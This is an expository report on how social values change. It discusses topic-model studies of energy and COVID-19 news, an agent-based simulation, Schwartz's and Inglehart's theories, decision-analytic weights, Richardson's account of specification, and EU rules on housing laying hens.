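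To study emergence, De Wildt and colleagues used a second collection, of articles on energy policy published between 1960 and 2020. The topic of sustainability was already present in the 1970s, though they had expected it to appear in the 1980s. Its share grew continuously, and by the end of the period it occurred in more than 40% of the articles. The word "sustainability" came into use only in the late 1980s. They conclude that the value emerged before it had its present name and before the Brundtland report, and suggest that authors may at first have expressed it with words like "renewable".

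After the oil crisis of 1973, a writer could recommend renewable energy simply because imported oil had become expensive and unreliable. Some of the early articles may therefore be about security of supply rather than concern for later generations. Someone would have to read a sample of the articles from the 1970s to find out what the writers cared about. The researchers also smoothed the yearly figures, which can make a rise seem to begin a little early, though hardly by a decade.

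The team applied the same method to the other four types of change in van de Poel's taxonomy:

| Type of change | What the researchers traced | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Change of relevance | Five values in articles on coal power, wind power, smart grids and electric vehicles | Efficiency and economic viability almost always came first. Justice appeared only in the 2010s and remained rare |
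| Relative importance | Five values in articles on nuclear energy | Economic viability led until the late 1980s, and safety afterwards |
| New conceptualisation | Eight meanings of privacy | Privacy of communication grew, but the meanings coexisted |
| New specification | Three approaches to nuclear safety | Passive safety, which relies on natural forces such as gravity, spread from the late 1980s without replacing the others |

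The finding about justice helps to distinguish changes in society from changes in a technology. Coal power is far older than smart grids, yet justice became a topic in the literature on most of the technologies at about the same time. The researchers think it unlikely that these technologies all began to cause injustice at once, and suspect that a broader social development explains the timing.

None of these percentages directly measures how much people care about a value. A growing share of articles on safety may mean that safety matters more to engineers, or that they have found more ways to improve it. De Wildt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method shows correlations, not causes. Academic articles on energy policy are also better evidence about researchers than about voters or governments. Analysing newspapers and policy documents might give different dates.

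The guided method also cannot discover a value that has no name yet, because researchers have to know which value they are looking for before they can choose the anchor words. It can still date the emergence of a value that has already been named. De Wildt and colleagues think that an unguided model might pick up unexpected values if enough has been written about them. But too little would probably be written about a proto-value that a few people have worked out for one situation.

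### A simulated society

Texts do not show how a new value solved a problem for the people who wrote them. In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) used an agent-based model to study this. Such a model is a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow rules. They wanted to know whether a society that worked as van de Poel and Kudina describe would behave in recognisable ways.

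The agents in the simulation have needs, such as energy, and use technologies to meet them. They prefer technologies that their society's values make acceptable and that they have often used before. Each use can worsen a moral problem, whose severity ranges from zero to ten. A society that has the relevant value can notice the problem early, while a society without it notices only when the severity crosses a threshold. The agents can then raise the importance of the relevant value, temporarily or permanently, or try to invent a more acceptable technology. If the value does not exist yet, the program creates it. Values fade if the problems they address stop occurring.

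De Wildt and van de Poel illustrate this with a society that burns coal and values safety and reliability. At first nobody perceives the environmental damage. When it becomes severe enough, sustainability emerges as a value, coal becomes less acceptable, and the society may develop wind power. The turbines may then spoil the landscape or disturb people with their noise, and the process starts again.

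The researchers ran the simulation 7,168 times with different settings for six features, including how open the society was to change, how long it remembered unused values and how strongly its needs fluctuated. They looked for four phenomena and report that the model could reproduce all of them, though not always in detail:

- **Stable values.** Societies that forgot their values quickly discovered most problems late, through sheer severity, and accumulated more serious ones.
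- **Differences in openness.** The worst outcomes mostly occurred where large changes in needs hit societies with little openness to change. Open societies had fewer perceived problems but created more new ones.
- **Moral revolutions,** meaning large changes in the importance of values within a short time. Societies had about 30% more moral problems before a revolution than on average, and often only two values.
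- **Lock-in,** the continued use of a morally unacceptable technology. It occurred, but the researchers could not confirm their hypothesis that it results from value change combined with little innovation.

Some of these results depend heavily on the model's rules. The programmers had assumed that values help people notice moral problems, so it is not surprising that forgetful societies noticed them late. The researchers added the first phenomenon to the list late, after realising that values could vanish from their simulated societies, which seemed undesirable. They concede that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the pragmatist theory or from other choices they made in building the model. They also did not compare the results with real-world data, so they say they cannot conclude whether the model or the theory behind it is empirically adequate.

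The simulation is least informative about emergence itself. De Wildt and van de Poel treat emergence as an extreme case of value adaptation in which a value's importance rises from zero, which in this report's terms is a reweighting. The program supplies a value that matches the problem, so the agents never have to work out what the value is, which is the step van de Poel and Kudina wanted to explain. Agents in the same society also share the same values, so the model cannot represent a new value that teenagers adopt but their parents do not.

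### Schwartz's closed list

Schwartz's theory rules out the emergence of new values because its list of ten basic values is closed. The list is based on universal needs, namely people's needs as biological organisms, the need for social coordination, and the survival and welfare needs of groups.

Schwartz puts care for the environment under universalism, which he defines as concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, and his questionnaire asks respondents how important "protecting the environment" and "unity with nature" are to them. A defender of his theory can therefore argue that sustainability did not emerge as a new value, but that universalism gained weight in the late twentieth century and people found a new word for part of it. The objection has some force because psychologists have tested Schwartz's theory in many countries. De Wildt and van de Poel themselves accept that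 the theory may have much better empirical support than the pragmatist account.

One reply is that the two sides describe different things. Schwartz is concerned with what motivates individuals, whereas a social value is a standard people expect one another to respect. Someone in 1900 could love nature as much as any modern environmentalist, but could not have expected a company to justify a new factory as sustainable, because people did not yet hold companies to that standard. Both descriptions can be true, since an old motive can grow stronger in individuals while a new standard forms among them.

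Sustainability also does not fit neatly under universalism. The Brundtland definition requires development as well as protection, and people may want development for security or achievement, which Schwartz lists as separate values. He could answer that sustainability is a compound of basic values, and he may be right, but almost any new standard can count as a compound if the basic categories are broad enough. The list would then be closed only because nothing could show that it was incomplete.

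The history of such lists gives some reason for doubt. Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, on which Schwartz built, contained 36 values. The closest to environmental protection was "a world of beauty", which Rokeach explained as the beauty of nature and the arts. Schwartz published his ten values in 1992, five years after the Brundtland report. His theory may have captured a concern that people had always had and Rokeach had overlooked, or one that had recently become common. Surveys that began after any such change cannot show which is true.

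### Whether people create values or discover them

Moral realists object to the word "emergence". If values exist independently of what anyone thinks, ruining the earth for later generations was wrong in both 1713 and 1950, whether or not anyone had a word for it. On this view, people in the twentieth century discovered a value that already existed. Van de Poel explains that many realists can hardly avoid this conclusion because they are mainly interested in intrinsic values, which depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties, and they take those properties to be unchangeable.

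The objection matters less to the descriptive question than it seems to. A society's values, in the descriptive sense, are the standards its members actually use, and people can add to these by discovery as well as by invention. A realist can accept the whole history of sustainability, including its dates, and say that the value "became known" rather than "emerged". Nickel likewise says that his account does not imply that normative values themselves change in response to technology. Van de Poel recommends that researchers who explain value change remain agnostic about whether values are subjective or objective, and allow that the people they study may see them either way.

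Realists and pragmatists also disagree about how to judge whether a new value is correct. Realists can say that a society has the facts about value wrong, but they find it harder to explain how anyone comes to know those facts. Pragmatists, who regard values as tools, would ask whether the new value resolves the situation that gave rise to it. Van de Poel and Kudina stress that the answer is not just a matter of opinion. Whether a fishing fleet that adopts a sustainable quota still has fish to catch in twenty years depends largely on how the fish population responds. But a situation can also seem resolved because the new value has led the people who lose out to stop complaining, and pragmatists need a further reason to call that a failure.

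People may also find it hard to hold values that they regard as tools. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that people would probably give up their values if they came to see them as mere preferences or as serving a social function. He leaves open whether she is right. If she is, a new value such as sustainability may serve its function only among people who believe that they have discovered it.

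Some realists may argue that the underlying value was known all along. People have long thought it wrong to harm others for their own convenience. In the twentieth century they learned that burning coal or spraying pesticides could harm people who were far away or not yet born. On this view, sustainability is an old duty that has been respecified to include new requirements. The argument is strong where the harm is definite, as with poisoned water. It is weaker for the use of oil or ore that later generations might have wanted, because it is unclear whether leaving people less than they could have had counts as harming them.

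## Changes in the weight given to existing values

Much of what people call a change in values involves no new value. For example, a town that has long cared about both jobs and clean air may start to turn factories away because it now gives clean air more weight relative to jobs. Sometimes, though, a town's priorities stay exactly the same and it chooses differently because its circumstances have changed.

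### What a weight is

The most exact account of weights comes from decision analysts, who help governments and companies choose between options that are good in different ways. Their usual formula is the additive model:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, or U = Σ wᵢuᵢ for short.

Here uᵢ is how well an option does on value i, wᵢ is the weight of that value, and U is the option's overall score. Analysts usually scale each uᵢ from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best, and make the weights add up to 1. The weight of a value is then the overall score of an option that has the best outcome on that value and the worst on all the others. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, calls the weights "scaling constants", a term less likely to mislead than "importance".

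Weights determine trade-offs, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes as how much people must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. In his earlier paper, he imagined a plan for a large power plant beside a stream. Some people would sacrifice all the fish for another 1,000 megawatts, while others would not give up 1% of them, even if both groups agreed completely about what the plant would do to the fish.

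Adding up scores makes sense only if people's preferences on one value do not depend on how an option does on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, illustrates this with the example of choosing dinner. Most diners can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but many need to know the dish before they can choose a wine. Values can depend on each other in the same way. For example, freedom of movement may be worth little to someone too ill to leave the house. When values are linked like this, analysts turn to formulas that multiply scores, so that a very low score on one value pulls down the total however good the rest is.

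A weight also depends on the range of outcomes. Someone who considers price very important should still give it little weight if the five cars on her shortlist differ by only £200, and more if they differ by £2,000. Analysts therefore ask people to compare "swings", meaning how much it would matter to go from the worst outcome to the best on one value compared with doing so on another.

The manual follows a family choosing among seven toasters that cost between £18 and £30. They give the £12 price difference 30 of their 100 points. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the list toasts evenly enough, so evenness gets only 15 points. If the most expensive toaster had cost £24 instead, the price difference would have been £6. Price should then get 15 points against 70 for everything else, or about 18% of the total, if every pound matters equally to the family. Its weight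 would fall even though they cared just as much about money.

People who rate an attribute's importance directly tend to overlook its range across the options. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes Keeney's view that this is "the most common critical mistake", and describes an experiment by Fischer on job offers. Salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling the range of holidays should have doubled their weight relative to salary, but participants who rated importance directly did not raise it at all. Those who compared swings came closer. Fischer also describes the direct ratings as insensitive to range in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. In the experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people did adjust their weights,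 but by less than the theory requires.

This is a problem for surveys of values, which typically ask how important security is to someone without specifying a range. Respondents presumably have an ordinary range of dangers in mind. If a war or an epidemic widens that range, they may rate security as more important than before, even if they would give up no more for a given improvement in it. Strictly speaking, reweighting is a change in the wᵢ while the uᵢ, including their end points, stay the same. If people revise what counts as doing well on a value, the uᵢ change, which is closer to respecification.

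### The same weights in new circumstances

Suppose the people of a town all judge their lives by

U = 0.7 ln(income) + 0.3 ln(clean air).

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit count for less the more of it there already is. The weights in this formula compare equal percentage changes, so 1% more income adds 7/3 as much to U as 1% more clean air. A small extra unit of income adds 0.7/income, and a small extra unit of clean air adds 0.3/clean air. The most income that residents would give up for one more unit of clean air is the second divided by the first:

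(0.3/clean air) ÷ (0.7/income) = (3/7) × (income/clean air).

If the town starts with 100 units each of income and clean air, a unit of clean air is worth about 0.43 units of income. Then industry arrives, income doubles to 200, and clean air falls to 50. A unit of clean air is now worth about 1.71 units of income, four times as much as before. The weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, although residents may start buying air filters and voting for stricter rules on smoke, and a visiting journalist might well report that the town's values had changed.

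A real reweighting could have the same effect. With income and clean air both still at 100, weights of about 0.37 for income and 0.63 for clean air would also make a unit of clean air worth 1.71 units of income. The price people will pay therefore cannot show by itself whether their weights or their circumstances have changed. If the factories close and the old circumstances return, people whose weights never changed will go back to paying 0.43, while those who have come to care more about clean air will not. Another test is whether residents would still give up about 0.43% of their income for 1% more clean air. With the original weights they always would, however rich they were and however dirty the air.

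The test with percentages requires the right curve for each value. If the benefit of extra income falls faster than the logarithm implies, for example because income's contribution to U is −0.7/income, the same industrialisation makes people willing to give up eight times as much income for a unit of clean air. An analyst who assumed logarithms would explain a factor of four and wrongly attribute the remaining factor of two to a change in weights.

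The trade-offs people report can also depend on how researchers ask about them. In an online experiment with 53 people, Baron asked how much more they would pay for a CD player or a television to spend less time travelling to the shop. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player, and about $29 when they were buying a $270 television. People seem to judge an amount of money as a proportion of the price. Two surveys could therefore find different "weights" in the same people on the same day. Baron is more hopeful about a slower method, in which researchers show people the inconsistencies in their answers and ask them to resolve them.

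### Scarcity and upbringing in Inglehart's theory

Inglehart's theory of long-term value change rests on two hypotheses, only one of which is about changes in weights. According to the scarcity hypothesis, as van de Poel summarises it, people put material needs before freedom while those needs are hard to meet. As in the example of the town with different goods, fixed weights can explain this. A hungry person will give up a great deal of freedom for a little food, but will stop doing so once there is enough to eat.

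The socialisation hypothesis does require people to weight values differently. It holds that people's values reflect the conditions in which they grew up. Someone who grew up hungry would still put material security first after becoming comfortable, while a neighbour with the same income who never went without would give it less weight. As generations that grew up in security replace those that did not, a society gradually moves from "materialist" values, such as economic and physical security, towards "postmaterialist" ones, such as freedom and self-expression. The theory predicts that this shift will occur with little change in the weights that any one adult gives these values.

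To separate the two hypotheses, researchers could compare older and younger people who are equally well off now. If only present scarcity mattered, the two groups should have similar priorities. A difference would suggest that upbringing matters, but it could also be an effect of age, since the young may come to share their parents' priorities when they have children and mortgages. Researchers therefore have to follow people born in the same years over several decades.

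Inglehart also allows for quicker changes, for example during a recession. He expects these to cancel out eventually, while the changes between generations accumulate. Researchers could look for such a quick change during the COVID-19 pandemic, which made safety scarce almost everywhere within a few months.

### What newspapers wrote about during COVID-19

van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro (2022), in *COVID-19 and Changing Values*, traced eleven values in news articles, using the guided topic model that the Delft group had developed for research on energy. One collection contained 91,180 world news articles that Reuters published between January 2016 and March 2020. The others contained only articles about COVID-19, from the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa, India, Japan and South Korea. The first three of these ran until August 2020, and the other three until January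 2021.

The share of Reuters articles that dealt with health and safety rose from below 10% to above 50% in three months. The shares that dealt with democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality fell well below their usual range for the previous four years. Judging by the articles about COVID-19, the shock soon faded. At the start of the pandemic, at least 60% of these articles dealt with health and safety in all six countries, and up to 80% did in Japan and India. By April to June, the share had dropped to about 40%, where it stayed, while most other values became more frequent. The researchers call the pattern a "punctuated shock" and suspect that any long-term effect on values will be small.

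The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The Reuters collection ends in March 2020, so the later decline is visible only within articles about the pandemic. It may only reflect journalists turning from the disease itself to its effects on schools, jobs and elections. The rise may also partly reflect a growing number of articles about a disease, since the most typical terms in the topic for health and safety include "health minister" and "health officials". The researchers did, however, check by hand that articles assigned to a value dealt with it.

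As in the research on energy, a value can be mentioned more often without becoming more important. In the United States, the share of articles dealing with socio-economic equality rose from about 10% to about 40% by the summer. The researchers think the protests after the killing of George Floyd explain this better than the pandemic. In the four countries for which they had figures, newspapers wrote less about economic welfare where the economy had shrunk more. The researchers suggest that the coverage reflected how actively governments were countering the damage.

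In terms of the additive model, people's prospects of staying healthy suddenly worsened, so they would have given health more attention even if nobody's weights had changed. The percentages also do not behave like weights. One article can deal with several values, so all the percentages can rise at once, whereas weights that add up to one cannot all rise together.

One result seems to contradict the scarcity hypothesis. Coverage of democracy and privacy grew most in South Africa, where it reached about 40% of articles, and in India, where it reached about 30%. These are the poorest of the six countries, so on Inglehart's account such values should be less prominent there. The researchers speculate that laws and institutions in the other four countries protect these values better, so journalists there have less reason to discuss them. If so, fixed weights could also explain the result, because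 a little more privacy is worth more to people who have less of it. The South African articles all came from a single news site, so that country's figure may reflect the priorities of the site's editors more than those of South Africans.

### What people said when researchers asked them again

Surveys from the same period gave conflicting results. Steinert suggested in 2020 that fear spreading through social media would lead people to value security more. But Lampert and colleagues, who surveyed 24 countries in the first and fourth quarters of that year, found a small shift in the opposite direction. Van de Poel and his co-authors report that the average on an index of postmaterialism rose from 2.33 to 2.43 during a severe recession.

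van de Poel and colleagues argue that this survey missed the initial shock. Its first interviews ran from 23 January to 11 March 2020, when the news had already begun to change, so it may have recorded a recovery from the shock instead. They point out that the survey and the newspapers moved in the same direction for six of the eleven values during the pandemic, but for only two when they compared the newspapers with the years before it. Six out of eleven is about what tossing a coin would produce, so the dates of the interviews are the better argument. The researchers also checked their results against Schwartz's theory, in which some values rise as others fall, and found the expected direction for seven values out of ten. A coin would do at least as well about one time in six.

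A panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once, can better show whether individuals have changed. In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Reeskens, Muis and Sieben (2021) resurveyed Dutch people who had taken part in the European Values Study in 2017. Their values had remained largely stable, but their support for political institutions and leaders had risen, a "rally effect" that researchers have also seen in other crises.

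Longer panels show how stable values are in ordinary times. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* measured the values of the same adults seven times between 2008 and 2020. It calculated a rank-order correlation for each value, which is 1 if people ranked by how much they emphasize that value, such as security, stay in the same order in a later year, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.53 between consecutive waves, which were one to three years apart. Over the whole twelve years it was 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction.

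People's values probably did not change rapidly, even though the correlation after a year or two was only 0.53. If people had really changed that much between waves, and each change had built on the last, the correlations would multiply, leaving about 0.02 after six intervals. The correlation after twelve years was 0.44, which means that most of the movement between waves did not last. People had answered carelessly or been in an unusual mood, and later returned to roughly their usual priorities. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly corrects for this noise and suggests an underlying stability of about 0.8 over the twelve years. Some people may still have changed a good deal.

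Correlations of this kind cannot show whether a whole population has come to value something more or less. If security became more important to everyone in the panel by the same amount, their rank order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. To detect such a shift, researchers also have to compare averages.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed people from an average age of 21 in 1990 until their mid to late forties. The correlation between consecutive waves rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and from 0.43 to 0.64 for self-enhancement (power and achievement). This partly supports the socialisation hypothesis, since people's values became more settled, but they kept settling for two decades after the age at which Inglehart expects them to be largely fixed. Part of the increase could also be due to people answering questionnaires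 more consistently as they get older, and the last comparison included many more people than the first (3,289 against 878).

Larger shifts occur in childhood. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* reports on children whom researchers questioned four times in the early years of elementary school. The children's average score for self-enhancement fell from −0.38 in the first round to −0.79 in the last, a drop of about 0.6 standard deviations, while the other groups of values stayed level or rose slightly. The study followed the same children throughout, so the change occurred within individuals and not through one generation replacing another.

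### Three ways for an average to move

When a country's survey responses shift, on average, towards putting freedom above security, individuals may have changed their minds, younger people may have replaced older ones, or people may have begun to express different values without holding them.

Generational replacement changes a population's values slowly. Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people come of age, and that 70% of the young put freedom first, compared with 30% of those who die. The national figure then rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 8 points in a decade, although nobody has changed their mind. A process like this could produce the long drift that Inglehart describes, but not a jump of more than 40 points in three months, as in the Reuters articles. A panel that follows only its original members cannot detect replacement, because it never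 adds the people who come of age later. Researchers need new samples every few years, sorted by year of birth, to see whether the values within each generation have changed or only the mix of generations has.

People may also voice values because they think others hold them. Under pluralistic ignorance, as in Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting, private opinion can shift for years without any visible effect. Once people discover how many others agree with them, what they say in public may change within weeks, so an observer would date the change in values far too late. In an emergency, by contrast, people who think their neighbours are frightened may talk about little except health, even though their own priorities have not changed.

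To detect this, researchers can ask people privately what they value and what they believe others value. If answers to the first question stay steady while answers to the second change, expectations have changed but personal values have not. Neither an anonymous questionnaire about people's own priorities nor a count of newspaper articles can show this by itself. The difference between these two kinds of evidence may still explain why news coverage changed so much in 2020 while the Dutch panel's answers barely changed. Van de Poel and colleagues regard their method as better suited to social values than to personal ones.

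A change in what people voice can still be a real change in values. If the residents of a town come to expect one another to put health first, health has gained weight as a social value, even if none of them privately cares about it more than before.

### How long a change has to last

Researchers disagree widely about how long values take to change. Van de Poel notes that Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures, expected a change in cultural values to take 50 to 100 years unless an extreme event intervened, though later measurements of Hofstede's own dimensions suggest shorter periods. Inglehart distinguishes changes that cancel out from changes that accumulate. This distinction does not specify a number of years, and only hindsight can show which kind a given change was. Steinert connects the slowness of value change with the habits, norms and institutions that hold a society's values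 in place. Changes in laws and conventions often accompany a change in values, so a parliament's decision to make an emergency rule permanent after the emergency has ended may be a useful sign of such a change.

Whether a shift outlasts the circumstances that prompted it is a better sign of a change in weights than how long it lasts. During a twenty-year famine, people might put food before freedom the whole time with the same weights they had at the beginning. Someone who survives a serious accident, on the other hand, may decide within a week that family matters more than a career, and live accordingly for the rest of their life. For the pandemic, the test is whether people still gave up more money or freedom for a given reduction in risk after the danger had returned to roughly its 2019 level. Surveys from May 2020 could not show this, because the danger was still there.

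Even a shift that passes this test may come from new knowledge. People who learn how easily a virus spreads indoors may pay more for ventilation because they now expect it to prevent more illness, even though they give health the same weight as before. Researchers can check for this by asking what people would pay for a stated benefit, such as one fewer day of illness a year, instead of for ventilation.

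The distinction between changed weights and changed circumstances matters most for decisions that are hard to undo. Suppose planners had taken the priorities of April 2020 as permanent and rewritten a building code to put health above cost and comfort. If people's weights had not changed, new offices would have been more expensive and less pleasant than their users wanted once the danger passed. Planners who kept the old weights and treated the higher risk of infection as temporary could have required portable air filters while the risk lasted.

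## Changes in how a stable value is specified

Shipbuilders who switch from steel to plastic or composite hulls need different safety requirements, partly because many composites burn and steel does not. Van de Poel uses this as an example of a change in specification. The builders may want passengers to be as safe as before, and may give safety the same weight against cost, but they have to meet different requirements to keep passengers that safe.

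People can present almost any new rule as a better way of serving an old value, so a useful definition of specification has to exclude some of these rules.

### Richardson's conditions

Principles such as "respect patients' autonomy" and "do good" are too general to settle many cases, and they sometimes conflict. In "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson objected that people who weigh such principles against each other by intuition reach arbitrary answers. He proposed specification, which means making the principles more specific until it is clear what each requires in the case at hand. Paulo's *Specifying Specification* (2016) discusses the method as a way to keep the foundations of an ethical theory firmly connected to its applications.

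Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's conditions. One norm specifies another if:

1. everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of the specific norm also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the general one;
2. the specific norm adds substantive clauses, for instance about who should act, when, or by what means, and does not merely rearrange the general norm's logical form or create an exception;
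3. these clauses are relevant to the general norm.

The absolute counterpart of a norm is the same norm read as if it had no exceptions. Richardson needs this reading because most moral norms do have exceptions; a doctor, for example, may break a promise to save a life. If S(q) is the set of acts that satisfy the general norm on this strict reading, and S(p) is the set that satisfies the specific one, then every act in S(p) must also be in S(q).

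Furlan's example starts from the norm of respecting patients' autonomy. A more specific norm requires doctors to respect the autonomy of patients who are no longer competent by following their advance directives, the instructions they gave while competent. Following a directive is a way of respecting autonomy, at least for anyone who thinks that earlier wishes still count, so the first condition holds. The added clauses meet the second condition because they describe how and when to act, and the third because they bear on autonomy. "Respect patients' autonomy unless they are under eighteen" would fail the second condition because it only adds an exception. A rule to follow only directives written in blue ink would fail the third because the color of the ink has no bearing on autonomy.

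The first condition makes sense only for single acts. A doctor could follow every directive and still lie to conscious patients, so always obeying the specific norm does not guarantee always obeying the general one. A general norm therefore usually needs many specifications.

Furlan doubts that the method avoids weighing principles. When a patient refuses a beneficial treatment, doctors can remove the conflict by specifying "do good" as "give patients the beneficial treatments that they have not competently refused". They could also specify it as "give patients any treatment that is certain to save their lives". Both rules meet the conditions, so a doctor who prefers the first has apparently already decided that autonomy matters more here. Doctors can use Richardson's definition to check whether a rule is a specification of a principle, but not whether it is the best one.

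Furlan also objects that Richardson wants a specified norm both to preserve the content of the original and to change it, and he sees no convincing way to reconcile these aims. One way is to say that the general norm keeps its content while the rules under it change. This also extends the definition to changes over time. Respecification occurs when people keep a general norm but replace one specification of it with another. The new rule need not specify the old one.

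### Housing for hens

The European rules for laying hens are an example of such a replacement. In *Council Directive 88/166/EEC* (1988), the Council of the European Communities required at least 450 square centimetres of cage per hen, in new cages from 1988 and in all battery cages from 1995. The Council conceded in the preamble that battery cages, then the most common way to produce eggs in the Community, might sometimes cause "unnecessary and excessive suffering".

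The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) replaced these rules. From 1 January 2003, farmers could not install any more battery cages and had to give each hen in existing ones at least 550 square centimetres. They had to stop using battery cages by 1 January 2012, though the French island of Mayotte later received an extension until the end of 2017. Farmers could still use larger "enriched" cages with a nest, perches and litter.

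| Housing | Minimum area per hen | Minimum height | Fittings for the hens' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cage, 1988 rules | 450 cm² | 40 cm over 65% of the area, 35 cm elsewhere | None |
| Battery cage, 2003 to 2011 | 550 cm² | As before | None |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | 45 cm over the usable area, 20 cm elsewhere | Nest, litter, 15 cm of perch per hen |
| Barns and other systems without cages | About 1,110 cm² of usable area | 45 cm | One nest per seven hens (or a shared nesting area), 250 cm² of litter and 15 cm of perch per hen |

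The area for a caged hen grew by two thirds, from a square about 21 cm on each side to one about 27 cm on each side. The more important change was in the norms that connect the value to these figures. The 1988 rules mainly ensured that a hen could stand, eat and drink. The 1999 rules also required that she be able to lay in a nest, perch and scratch, which a larger wire floor alone would not have allowed.

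Judging by the documents, the value itself changed much less. When the Council adopted the 1988 rules, it cited a European convention on farm animals that the Community had approved in 1978. The convention's principles include housing suited to animals' physiological and behavioural needs. The Council also asked for a report on new research into hens' welfare, and it cited that report in the preamble to the 1999 directive. The report had concluded that hens could not meet certain needs in battery cages. In 2008 the European Commission called animal welfare "a core value for EU citizens", according to Parltrack, a database of European lawmaking.

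None of this proves that legislators gave animal welfare the same weight as before. Better housing can reduce production, and legislators who accept that loss may have come to care more about hens. Both directives also reflect concern for the economic effects on farmers. Still, new evidence about hens and an unchanged concern for their needs would be enough to explain the new rules.

The case also shows that Richardson's definition of specification is stricter than designers' use of the word. Parts of an enriched cage may be only 20 cm high, which the 1988 rules did not allow anywhere in a cage, so the new rule is not simply a narrower version of the old one. It is also doubtful that the figure of 450 square centimetres ever specified the norm that housing should suit a hen's needs. If hens cannot meet some of their needs in a battery cage, a farmer could comply with the figure and still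 violate the norm, so the figure would fail Richardson's first condition. In 1988 the Council did not claim that complying was enough, and described its measures as a first step.

The Delft researchers count a requirement as a specification if people adopt it for the sake of a value, whether or not it achieves its purpose. This looser sense is more useful for describing value change. Under a stricter sense, historians would have to find out what hens need before they could classify legislation about them as a specification.

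The debate in 2026 is about whether to allow cages at all. *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the EU intends to ban cages for laying hens as part of its Livestock Strategy. After 1.4 million people signed a citizens' initiative, the Commission promised to propose a ban for all farmed species by 2023, according to Compassion in World Farming's campaign page *It's time to end cages*. The Commission later set the end of 2026 as the date for its proposals on hens. A leaked plan includes a twelve-year transition, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

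In November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found that the European Commission had failed in its obligations by not updating its timetable for a proposal on cage-free reform (European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform*, 2026). Enriched cages remain legal for now.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about dates. Humane World for Animals' *12 years is too long* welcomed the leaked plan but objected that millions of hens could stay in cages for years. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, the discussion after van de Poel's 2018 lecture on the value hierarchy raised the more basic question of whether anyone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Engineers who work out what welfare requires of a cage have already assumed there will be one, and respecifying the value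 at a higher level can remove that assumption.

### Concepts and conceptions

A sceptic could reply that legislators' idea of animal welfare changed between 1988 and 1999. Philosophers would call this a new conception of the same concept. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that people who disagree about justice can still agree that institutions should make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when assigning basic rights and duties, and should strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept of justice, and a conception of justice is a theory about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

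In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin used the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has certain acts in mind. But if one of them later convinces him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it from the start, because he had asked them to follow the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it.

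In reconceptualisation, then, people replace one conception with another. In respecification they keep their conception and revise what it requires in a particular setting.

Besides privacy as secrecy and as control, van de Poel describes a third conception, contextual integrity, which comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Most people find it appropriate for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical data. A health app that sends records to an employer after the patient taps "agree" could satisfy privacy as control if the patient was properly informed and free to refuse. It would probably still violate contextual integrity, which requires designers to establish the norms for sharing beforehand and build them into the app.

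One can distinguish the two kinds of change by asking whether the old conception would have led to the new requirement once people knew the new facts. For hens, the answer depends on which conception legislators held. Many ethologists, who study animal behaviour, define welfare as meeting an animal's behavioural needs. Others define it as how the animal feels, which they may try to measure through stress. Veissier and colleagues point out in *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* that choosing a definition is itself a value-laden decision.

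If legislators already understood welfare in 1988 as having one's needs met, the requirement for a nest followed from research showing that hens need one, and the change was a respecification. If they understood welfare only as the absence of suffering, as their remark about battery cages may suggest, they had partly reconceptualised it by 1999. The first reading seems somewhat better supported, because the convention they cited already referred to behavioural needs.

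### One lunch or many

Van de Poel and Kudina's story about lunch, in which Jane takes three of the four slices of bread and leaves one for her less hungry brother Bob, is simple enough to calculate. If justice means equal shares, each of them gets two slices. If it means shares in proportion to need, then

share = 4 × (own need ÷ total need).

Jane gets three slices if she needs three times as much as Bob. When they are equally hungry, both conceptions give each sibling two slices, so they could share many lunches without discovering that they understand justice differently. Neither conception specifies the other in Richardson's sense, because dividing the bread three and one is not a way of dividing it equally. Both can specify the more general norm of dividing food justly.

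Jane's choice at the next lunch where Bob is hungrier would help show whether this was value dynamism, which is limited to one situation, or value adaptation, which carries over to others. If she insists on two slices each, her reinterpretation applied only to the first lunch. If she gives Bob three, it has carried over, at least for her. If she takes three herself again, justice probably had little to do with her choice at the first lunch. Van de Poel and Kudina say it would make sense for Jane to involve Bob in the decision, which would also guard against interpretations that happen to suit her.

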